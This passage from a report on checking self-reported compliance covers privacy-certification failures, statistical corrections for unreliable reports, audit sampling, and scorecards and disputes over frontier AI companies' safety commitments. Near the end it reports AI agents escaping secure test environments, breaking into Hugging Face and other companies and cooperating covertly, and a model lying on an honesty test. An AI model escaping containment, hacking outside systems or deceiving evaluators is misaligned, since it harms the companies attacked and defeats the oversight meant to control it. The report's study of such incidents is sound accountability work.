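TRUSTe's own promises were also inaccurate. In 2008 Connolly found that 26 companies TRUSTe listed as certified under its Safe Harbor programme weren't current Safe Harbor members. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it advertised between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle, and the FTC (2015) then finalised an order forbidding it to misrepresent its certification process.

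TRUSTe said that it had missed under 10% of the checks due and that these involved clients with multi-year contracts, according to The New York Times' *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014). Most of these clients had two-year contracts, and TRUSTe had reviewed them every other year. The checks therefore weren't missed by chance, and anyone at TRUSTe who compared the contracts with the website could have seen the problem. In its announcement, the FTC didn't say how many clients would have failed the missed checks.

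TRUSTe, like the pollution auditors in Gujarat, depended on fees from the companies it judged. It became a for-profit company in 2008, but many clients' privacy policies still called it a non-profit, in wording TRUSTe had supplied. Connolly pointed this out that year, and the FTC included it in its case against TRUSTe six years later.

### App privacy labels

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label for each app in its store, listing what data the app collects and why. Google introduced a similar section for Android apps in 2022. Researchers can run an app, record the data it sends, and compare this with the label. These comparisons provide some of the best evidence on whether privacy claims are true.

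*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) examined 1,759 iPhone apps, about 22% of which had labels saying they collected no data. Of the apps with these labels, 80% contained at least one tracking library (ready-made code from another company), and 69% contacted a known tracking service the first time the app opened. Contact alone doesn't prove that a label is false, because Apple doesn't count data as collected if a company uses it only to answer a request and then discards it. So the 69% is best read as the share of "no data" labels that deserve investigation.

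The rate was also high on Android. Arkalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, used automated software to operate almost 5,000 apps and found that 81% misrepresented the data they collected or shared. This figure counts apps, so the share of individual statements that were false would be lower.

The Android study helps somewhat to separate error from concealment. Code from other companies was the most common source of mismatches, and a developer may not know what that code sends. But 41% of cases involved the app's own core code, which its developer had less excuse for misunderstanding. The researchers also blamed loopholes in Google's instructions, which made it easy to leave things out.

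Li and colleagues (2022) watched 12 iPhone developers complete privacy labels for their own apps. The developers misunderstood some of Apple's definitions, and their mistakes included both omitting data that their apps collected and declaring data that they didn't. A developer trying to hide something would have no reason to declare extra data. Twelve volunteers are too few to show how common honest mistakes are, and a developer who was deliberately deceiving users would be unlikely to volunteer.

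The rates below aren't directly comparable, because some count companies or apps and others count claims.

| Scheme | Status, and who reported | Who checked, and how they chose cases | What they found | Overstatement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor, compliance (2008) | Voluntary to join; companies certified themselves | Privacy consultant; every entry on the list | 348 of 1,109 current members met a basic test of one principle | 45% to 69% of current members, depending on two judgements |
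| Safe Harbor, membership (2008 and 2013) | Voluntary; companies' own websites | The same consultant; websites compared with the official list | 206 false claims in 2008, 427 in 2013 | About 16%, then about 12% of claims, if all members advertised |
| Safe Harbor, policies (2004) | Voluntary to join; companies certified themselves | European Commission and academics; random 10% of members | Relatively few policies reflected all seven principles | Not known |
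| US websites (2000) | Voluntary; sites' own privacy statements | FTC; random sample of 335 busy sites | 57% allowed other companies' cookies, and 22% of those said so | Not known; most sites were silent |
| TRUSTe's yearly checks (2006–2013) | Voluntary; TRUSTe described its own checks | FTC investigation | More than 1,000 skipped | Under 10% of checks due, by TRUSTe's count |
| TRUSTe seals (2006) | Voluntary; TRUSTe certified paying clients | Academic, using automated tests of over 500,000 sites | 5.4% of certified sites untrustworthy, against 2.5% of others | Not known; the tests didn't measure TRUSTe's rules |
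| Apple privacy labels (2022 study) | Required by the store; developers | Academics; 1,759 apps | 69% of apps with "no data" labels contacted a tracking service | Up to 69% of "no data" labels |
| Google data safety section (2024 study) | Required by the store; developers | Academics; almost 5,000 apps | Mismatch between disclosures and behaviour | 81% of apps had at least one |

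## How can a regulator estimate true compliance from unreliable reports?

Under earlier cybersecurity and privacy schemes, between about an eighth and two-thirds of compliance claims may have been false. That range is too wide for a regulator to guess how far to discount new self-reports. Instead, the regulator can inspect a random sample of the companies that filed reports and use the results to correct the reported compliance rate for all of them.

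### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 companies have signed a code, and 800 of them claim to comply. The regulator inspects 100 of the 800 at random and finds that 60 comply. It also inspects a random 50 of the 200 that made no claim and finds that five comply. These five may have misread the code, or their lawyers may have advised them to say nothing.

The regulator applies each result to the group it came from:

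true rate = (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.48 + 0.02 = 50%

Half of the signatories comply, not 80%. The inspections imply roughly these numbers:

| | Complies | Doesn't comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to comply | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| Makes no claim | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

A different 150 inspections would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error, which measures this variation, is the square root of (0.8² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) + (0.2² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 50), or about four percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from 42% to 58%. The interval is wide, but all of it is far enough below 80% to show that the 80% figure is wrong.

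Inspecting companies that admit to failing can improve the estimate, because some of them may actually comply. In this example, assuming that none of them do would have changed the estimate by only two points, but the error can be larger when many companies wrongly report failing. According to *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013), a farm survey by the US agriculture department's statistics agency was biased because it recorded farms as non-farms more often than it recorded non-farms as farms.

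### The Rogan–Gladen formula

Doctors have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to find out how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and worked out the correction. Applied to compliance, it is:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

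Sensitivity is the share of compliant companies that claim to comply, here 480 of 500, or 0.96. Specificity is the share of non-compliant companies that don't claim to comply, here 180 of 500, or 0.36. The true rate is therefore (0.80 + 0.36 − 1) ÷ (0.96 + 0.36 − 1) = 0.16 ÷ 0.32 = 50%, as before.

Both compliant and noncompliant companies may claim to comply, so the reported rate equals sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive the formula in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* by solving this equation for the true rate.

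A regulator that has just inspected a sample doesn't need the formula, since the weighted average gives the same answer. The formula is more useful a year later, when the regulator has new self-reports but no new inspections. If the reported rate has risen from 80% to 84% and companies are as truthful as before, the true rate has risen from 50% to 62.5%. The formula divides the change in the reported rate by 0.32, so a four-point rise in reported compliance means a 12.5-point rise in true compliance.

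Treating a rise in reported compliance to 84% as real improvement is risky. The reported rate would also reach 84% if no company had improved but 72% of the non-compliant ones claimed to comply, up from 64%. The regulator would need new inspections to tell the two cases apart.

The formula fails if compliant and non-compliant companies are equally likely to claim compliance, because the denominator is then zero and the reports contain no information about the true rate. It can also give impossible results. With the error rates above, the reported rate should be between 64% and 96%, and a reported rate of 60% would give an estimated true rate of −12.5%. Edwards and colleagues note that such a result means the error rates don't fit the group. The regulator then at least knows to inspect again.

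Their medical example shows how a small validation study can make a corrected estimate very uncertain. Of 225 pregnant people who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors reduced the estimate to 2.4%, but its standard error was larger, at 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance arose because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

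Researchers now use the same formula to correct the scores that one AI model gives another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. A regulator should use one of the newer methods to calculate the interval, because the one Rogan and Gladen proposed is known to perform poorly (*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*).

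### How much are the self-reports worth?

Statisticians call this design double sampling or two-phase sampling. An investigator collects cheap information about many units and expensive information about a few. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) traces the idea to a 1938 paper by Neyman. In the 1970s Tenenbein adapted it to yes-or-no classifications, using a cheap, error-prone method and an expensive, error-free one. *A two‐phase sampling scheme with applications to auditing* (Barnett, Haworth and Smith, 2001) applied it to the work of external auditors such as the UK's National Audit Office, who have to judge accounts partly from information that isn't fully accurate.

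Self-reports save a regulator money only if they are fairly reliable. In the worked example, they were so unreliable that using them barely improved the estimate. Combining them with 150 inspections gave a margin of error of 7.9 points, compared with 8.0 points if the regulator had ignored them and inspected 150 of the 1,000 signatories at random.

The regulator could reduce the margin slightly by moving inspections to the group it is less sure about. With 130 inspections of claimants and 20 of the others, the margin falls to 7.2 points. Better reports would help much more. If 95% of claimants complied and only 5% of the others did, the original 150 inspections would give a margin of 3.6 points, compared with 6.7 if the regulator ignored the reports.

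A regulator that can afford only 150 inspections should therefore not expect a thousand questionnaires to make up for the inspections it can't afford. The questionnaires still let it measure the overstatement rate, here 40% (40 of the 100 claimants inspected), which may interest it as much as the compliance rate.

### Inspections that follow suspicion

The correction works only if the regulator chooses companies at random within each group. Most regulators have more results from complaints, lawsuits and tip-offs, but those results give the wrong rate even if every inspection is accurate.

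Suppose again that half of the 1,000 signatories comply. Complaints lead inspectors to 40 companies that don't comply and ten that do, so 20% of the inspected companies pass. If the complaints are better informed the next year and lead to 45 companies that don't comply and five that do, the pass rate falls to 10%. A newspaper could report that compliance had halved, although no company had changed its behaviour. Likewise, nobody can use the failure rate among the US defence contractors that government assessors visited to estimate the rate among the rest.

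*Overcoming Obstacles to Measuring Compliance* (2007), by the Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector General, made the same criticism of US environmental enforcement. States mostly inspected sites where they expected to find violations, so the resulting rates were biased. They resisted random inspections because visiting sites with no violations seemed a poor use of limited staff. That objection is reasonable if the only purpose of an inspection is to catch violators.

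The watchdog found five federal programmes that had overcome the same resistance. All five combined random inspections with targeted ones. The workplace safety agency, for instance, spent 55% of its inspection resources on statistical samples and 45% on complaints and known violators. Random inspections also revealed risks that inspectors hadn't suspected and showed whether the targeting worked. The Labor Department's wage inspectors switched from surveying industries every year to every five years, because annual surveys left too little time to analyse the results and fix problems. The EPA accepted the watchdog's recommendations, but fourteen years later the EPA Office of Inspector General (2021) reported that the agency still did not measure noncompliance rates.

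The US Internal Revenue Service audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. It separately audits suspicious returns to collect money, but leaves these out of its estimate of how much income individuals misreport. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used data from the random audits to test whether one set of audits could both collect money and estimate misreporting. When they picked only the returns that a model predicted would yield the most money, their estimate of misreporting was badly biased. Adding even a few random picks greatly reduced the bias, but wasn't guaranteed to eliminate it.

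They chose risky tax returns more often but kept the chance of choosing each one known. A regulator could do the same with companies. If it inspects suspicious companies with a probability of 50% and the rest with a probability of 5%, each suspicious company it inspects counts as two companies, and each other company it inspects counts as 20. Weighting the results this way gives an unbiased estimate, though a less precise one than an ordinary random sample of the same size would give.

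This method requires known probabilities, which researchers estimating unpaid value-added tax in Italy didn't have. *VAT tax gap prediction* (2019) explains that the authorities kept their criteria for choosing firms to audit confidential, and that those criteria were probably related to evasion. The researchers had to use a statistical model to estimate evasion among the firms that nobody had audited, so the result depends on the model's assumptions.

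Companies may also refuse inspection under a voluntary code. If 20 of the 100 randomly chosen claimants refuse and 54 of the other 80 comply, the compliance rate among the 100 could be anywhere from 54% to 74%. The overall rate would then be between 45% and 61%, even before allowing for sampling error, and a larger sample with the same refusal rate would not narrow this range. Edwards and colleagues accounted for the 19 people who declined an HIV test by giving more weight to similar people who accepted. This is less convincing for companies, since the ones with something to hide have the most reason to refuse. A better solution is to make consent to random inspection a condition of signing.

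### Borrowing an error rate from another scheme

A regulator that can't afford inspections might use an overstatement rate from an earlier scheme. It would conclude that 600 of its 800 claimants complied if it used the 25% found among Australian government bodies in 2017–18, but about 250 if it used the highest estimate for the Safe Harbor, 69%.

Even a scheme with equally honest companies can have a very different overstatement rate. In the worked example, 96% of compliant companies and 64% of non-compliant ones claim to comply. The share of claims that are false depends on how many companies comply in the first place:

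| True compliance rate | Companies claiming to comply, out of 1,000 | False claims among them | Overstatement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 928 | 64 | 7% |
| 50% | 800 | 320 | 40% |
| 20% | 704 | 512 | 73% |

A regulator is therefore safer borrowing sensitivity and specificity than an overstatement rate, but both also change with the penalties for lying, the wording of the questions and the chance of an inspection. Defence contractors lowered their self-reported scores when they heard that assessments were about to begin, and companies that sign a pledge without inspections have no such reason to be careful.

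The UK's tax authority, HMRC, has had trouble using corrections borrowed from the US. Auditors miss some unpaid tax, so HMRC multiplies what they find by a "non-detection multiplier". According to HMRC's *Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps* (2020), it had used American multipliers since 2005, based on US audits from the late 1970s and early 1980s, and matched them to British taxpayers as best it could. The International Monetary Fund recommended in 2013 that HMRC develop its own. HMRC considered newer American multipliers but rejected them because their taxpayer groups didn't correspond to British ones. An AI regulator should be wary of taking a correction from pollution audits or privacy policies, since even two tax authorities can't easily share one.

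### When inspectors miss things

The worked example assumed that inspectors are always right. If they miss one non-compliant company in ten and never fail a compliant one, the 500 failures projected from their inspections are 90% of the real number. About 556 companies don't comply, and the true compliance rate is 44%, not 50%. More inspections of the same quality would narrow the interval around the estimate but wouldn't correct this error.

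The error can be very large. To estimate unpaid tax among small businesses and self-employed people who file their own tax returns, HMRC multiplied the amount found in random audits by about 1.9 in its central estimate, with a range from 1.0 to 3.1. If auditors found £100 million, HMRC would estimate about £190 million, with a range from £100 million to about £310 million.

A regulator can have a second, more expert auditor recheck a random sample of the first auditor's work. *Double Checking for Two Error Types* explains how to combine the two sets of results, assuming the second auditor makes no mistakes. HMRC rejected expert reviews because they would cost too much, delay cases and still not catch everything. Instead, it asked groups of experienced auditors to estimate anonymously how much auditors miss, over three rounds, and showed them the group's average between rounds. This method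 is cheap, but another panel might give a different estimate. HMRC still used random enquiries as one of the main sources for its 2025 estimates.

### How many clean items are enough?

Sometimes a regulator doesn't need a rate and only wants to know that faults are rare. If at least 5% of a company's access approvals were faulty, a randomly chosen approval would be clean at most 95% of the time, and 59 in a row would all be clean with a probability of at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. An examiner who checks 59 and finds no fault can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are faulty. Stricter limits need many more items:

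| To be 95% confident that fewer than this share are faulty | Clean items needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of a company's items break the code, a regulator needs to check about 60 randomly chosen items and find no violations. The shortcut is to divide three by the share, here 5%. The company's total number of items hardly matters unless that total is small. If it has only 100 approvals, 45 clean ones are enough.

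The examiner should decide in advance what to do about a fault. A plan that allows one fault needs 93 items. An examiner who starts with 59, finds one fault and then extends the sample to 93 gives the company a second chance, and a company with 5% faulty approvals would pass about 7.5% of the time. Examiners who notice only four faults in five need 74 clean items instead of 59.

### Six to twenty frontier companies

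Very few companies develop frontier AI. Six signed the Joint Commitment, and about 20 signed the EU Code, though not all of those develop frontier models.

A regulator should check every company rather than a sample. If it inspects six of 12 companies and finds that three comply, the total could still be anywhere from three to nine. The public also needs to know which companies comply, since a lapse at one could do enormous harm however well the others behave. Similarly, an older EPA study found that state environmental agencies had statistically valid compliance rates only where they inspected at least 80% of the sites, a "near census".

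Sampling is still useful inside each company, where there are many events to choose from. A company might approve 40,000 requests for access to its model weights in a year, and an examiner could check a random 59 of them against the jobs of the staff who got access. Doing this at six companies would mean checking 354 requests, and at 20 companies 1,180. If exactly 5% of approvals were faulty at each of the 20 companies, the examiner should expect about one company to have a clean sample by chance.

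Other events are too few to sample. If a company releases eight models in a year, the examiner should read all eight safety reviews. Unusual events need their own sample. If 1% of access requests are emergency approvals that skip the normal steps, a random sample of 59 requests has a 55% chance of containing none of them, although they may be the riskiest.

The correction for unreliable reports also works inside a company. Under the Joint Commitment, for example, the external auditor could use it on the internal team's checks. If the internal team passes 98% of approvals, the auditor could recheck 100 of those it passed and 50 of those it failed. If 95 of the 100 and 5 of the 50 were sound, the estimated true rate would be (0.98 × 0.95) + (0.02 × 0.1), or about 93%.

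An examiner can learn little about a rare, grave failure this way. If one of the 40,000 approvals let a thief copy the weights, a sample of 59 would have about a 0.15% chance of including it. An examiner who finds 59 clean approvals can be confident only that fewer than 2,000 of the 40,000 were faulty. A thief who got in without asking for approval wouldn't appear in the list.

Even a sample of 20,000 approvals would give only a 50% chance of finding the theft, so for this kind of failure the examiner has to check everything that could matter, such as every transfer of weight files out of secure storage. Software can search a full year of transfer logs, and people can then investigate the few transfers without a good explanation.

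## How well is it known whether frontier AI companies keep their commitments?

A regulator can correct unreliable reports only by inspecting a random sample of companies or records, and nobody has published such inspections of frontier AI companies. Researchers have scored the companies, mostly on documents the companies chose to publish. From these documents, researchers can tell when a company has not published something it promised to publish, but rarely whether it kept its promises about what it does in private.

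### Thirty questions about the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed attempt, scoring all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using words from the original text. The promise of adversarial testing, for example, became three indicators: whether a company tests its models itself, whether it brings in outside experts, and whether the tests cover all the listed risks. The researchers also wrote criteria for awarding each point. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams, which required a company to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act.

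Wang and colleagues used what companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, such as safety reports, research papers and blog posts. They searched by hand, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so each company controlled the evidence about itself.

In Wang and colleagues' study, two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the other 117 and settled on a score for each. Wang and colleagues call the 75.6% substantial agreement, but two people who each said yes at random half the time would agree on about half of the scores. The researchers attributed the disagreements mainly to ambiguous wording and to uneven detail in companies' documents.

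The method the researchers describe doesn't include a chance for companies to see their scores and object. They did read what eight of the companies had said about meeting the commitments, and rejected some of the claims. Meta said it had shared information by publishing its models' abilities and limitations, but the researchers gave points for information sharing only when it went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but didn't say that the programme covered its AI systems.

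The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%. Average scores also varied a lot between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | Behind the average |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and audio | 92% | Eight companies made no such models and got full marks |
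| Public reporting | 64% | Five of the 16 had reported their safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Meta got the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse |
| Sharing information | 53% | Every company got one point for belonging to the same government consortium |
| Adversarial testing | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered all the listed risks |
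| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies got no points |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | The average depends on how one company is scored |

The last row has two figures because the study's text lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points for protecting weights, while its scorecard gives Palantir all three points. Those points raise the average from 17% to 23%. The abstract of the published version by Wang and colleagues gives the lower figure and an overall average of 52%.

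For most of the commitments, a zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence of compliance, not that they proved a breach. Public reporting is the exception, because a company that promised to publish its safety evaluations and has published none has probably broken its promise, unless it had no model covered by the commitments. Eleven companies were in that position.

Scoring can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues credited companies for steps in the right direction even if they also took steps in the opposite direction. They gave Google, Meta and Microsoft the point for including AI systems in their bug bounties. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported in 2024 that all three programmes excluded important safety problems, such as jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards. Zach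 Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies, told Transformer that such programmes technically met the commitment because its wording was so vague.

The study also scored commitments that didn't apply to a company inconsistently. Companies that made no images or audio got full credit for marking them, while companies that mostly didn't develop models got zeros for protecting weights. Leaving out the 32 points given for marking nonexistent images and audio would lower the overall average from 53% to 50%.

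### What the AI Safety Index grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses more recent evidence and has a much broader scope. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblower protection. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a 35-question survey. It also used press reports, which Wang and colleagues had excluded. Seven experts then graded the areas they knew best from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades.

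| Company | Overall grade | Answered the survey | Seoul commitments, as the index recorded them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Yes | Framework published and, by its own account, mostly in operation |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Yes | Framework published, implementation in progress |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Yes | Framework published, implementation in progress |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Yes | Framework published and mostly in operation |
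| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Yes | Signed, no published framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | No | Not signed |
| xAI | F (0.65) | No | Framework published, implementation in progress |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No | Not signed |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | No | Signed, no published framework |

On this scale, an A is worth 4.0 and a C+ is worth 2.3. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below a C+, which may explain why the institute gives it a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text.

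These grades mainly measure how good a company's practices are, not whether it keeps its commitments. Only one of the 37 indicators concerns the Seoul commitments, and another records whether companies endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which none of them had promised to support. A company that had promised little could therefore keep every promise and still get a D.

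The institute used the survey to fill gaps in the public record, and some of the answers were unflattering. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". It also indicated that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although California's law already obliged it to report some of them. It may have taken the question to be about its own voluntary policies. But the institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. The index's description of Anthropic's framework as mostly in operation, for example, repeats Anthropic's own answer.

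The panel also handled missing evidence differently from Wang and colleagues. The institute left out spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it, whereas Wang and colleagues gave companies zeros. On whistleblowing, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and lets each reviewer decide how much each indicator matters, so outsiders can't calculate how often the seven reviewers agreed.

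The institute isn't a neutral observer. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several members of its panel share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, because the businesses that use those models add their own safety controls.

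Readers can check whether a company has published a framework, whatever they think of the institute. Whether a company gets a C+ or a B depends much more on the panel's standards, and a panel less worried about catastrophic risk might have graded every company higher. The order of the companies is probably more reliable than the grades. Wang and colleagues, using different evidence, also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top.

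The Future of Life Institute's website still listed the summer edition as its latest in early December 2026. The grades therefore don't reflect OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face, or anything the companies have done since.

### Are companies becoming less open?

Stanford researchers publish a broader measure of openness, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power they used for training.

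Some of the fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* explains that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators. That edition also added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and adding secretive companies lowers the average even if the other companies' scores stay the same. The new companies can't explain why Meta's own score fell from 60 to 31, though the revised indicators may account for part of it. Scoring the same companies on only the unchanged indicators would show how much openness had declined.

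Companies can reply to this index by describing their own practices. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven companies did so in 2025, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, while the researchers wrote the reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI. In 2024, developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of almost 17 of the 100 indicators. If companies had been equally forthcoming about the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues would have had new evidence on about five of their 30 indicators for each company.

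A low transparency score isn't evidence of a broken promise, because no company promised the White House that it would disclose its training data. But transparency research can reveal gaps in what the commitments cover. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026) describes a review of 30 AI agents, based on evidence up to the end of 2025. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of them and no third-party test results for 23. Only four had a safety report about the agent itself. A company could publish a full report on a model, as it promised, and say nothing about the risks of an agent that uses the model to browse the web and spend money.

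### Who published a safety framework

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest of the Seoul commitments to check. Signatories agreed to release their thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, as the law firm Freshfields noted. Anthropic had published a framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, so those three can't be credited to the promise. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline had some effect.

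In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies with published frameworks. Ten of them were among the original 16 signatories, so 63% of that group had kept the promise to publish one. The other two, Nvidia and the start-up Magic, were among the four companies that joined later. Across all 20 signatories, the figure was 60%.

METR named six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. It treated IBM and Samsung as special cases. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as failing to honour the commitment. Counting IBM and Samsung as compliant would raise the rate to 70%, although METR says IBM's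 document doesn't address severe risks.

By June 2026, more than two years after signing, Mistral and Z.ai had not published a framework. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies make few voluntary safety pledges partly because their regulators expect different things of them. That explanation is reasonable for a company that never signed but weaker for Z.ai, which did.

Having a framework is a low bar. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI rated the 12 frameworks against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%, and a company that combined the best practices from all the frameworks would score 54%. They found that vague commitments make it hard to determine whether a company has kept them. The institute's reviewers used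 SaferAI's indicators when they graded safety frameworks, so the two low ratings are not fully independent.

### Four disputed cases

The Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, has collected cases in which it believes companies broke their own rules. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the group, describes several of these cases and includes some of the companies' replies.

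When its framework was due in February 2025, xAI published a draft that consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, six months late. It barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher argues that loss of control is, if anything, a greater risk with models that act on their own, as coding models do.

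This is the clearest of the four cases, because xAI had committed to a numerical limit and its model exceeded it. The only dispute is whether the rule covered that model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance can move a score by about three points in either direction, so a company could get under the limit by repeating the test, without making its model any more honest.

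The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 involved the first public allegation that a company had broken California's SB 53. The Hugging Face incident later revived the dispute. In its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said it was treating the model as a high cybersecurity risk and "activating the associated safeguards", though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledges on page 29 of the report that the safeguards may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

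In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that the safety report had clarified it. It argued that the model hadn't shown it could work independently for long periods, but also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

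OpenAI published the framework, so anyone can form a view on what it required, but outsiders know much less about whether the model could work independently for long periods, because OpenAI ran the tests. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently, which is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The law also exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so OpenAI might win in court even if a judge preferred the critics' reading of the framework. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

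**Google's late report.** On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". When asked whether it had published any, Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that further evaluations had confirmed the update's safety.

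The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, the public had used a new frontier model for seven days without a safety report on it. Google may still have done the testing it promised, but only the company's records would show when.

In September 2026 the Midas Project made a second allegation under SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This allegation is easier to test than the February one because a reviewer could check what OpenAI promised to publish, by when, and whether the documents exist, without judging what the models can do.

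These cases come from a group that looks for violations, so they don't show how often companies break their rules. They also involve only companies that publish rules specific enough to break, which leaves out Mistral because it has never published a threshold.

### What companies have admitted

Companies have reported some of their own failures. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days later than its policy required, and said that the delay had posed little risk. Disclosing a small lapse that nobody outside the company would have noticed is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that someone was comparing the company's conduct with its policy. But it doesn't rule out larger failures that the company missed or didn't disclose.

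The July 2026 incident was far more serious. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and it then emerged that Anthropic's agents had also escaped supposedly secure test environments and hacked into companies (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A stronger law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the request could serve its commercial interests as well as public safety.

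OpenAI also reported what looks like compliance with the hardest promise. In August it determined that its Astra system might have reached the critical cybersecurity threshold in its framework, and it paused some frontier training, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The new monitoring required about 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web. In November, OpenAI said that it now monitored all internal uses of its models that involve tools, and that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

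A pause is expensive, so a company has little reason to announce one unless it believes the danger is real or expects the announcement to help its reputation. But the public knows about the pause, its scope and its length only from OpenAI, because outsiders can't see when a company stops training a model the way they can see a release.

### When a company rewrites its own rules

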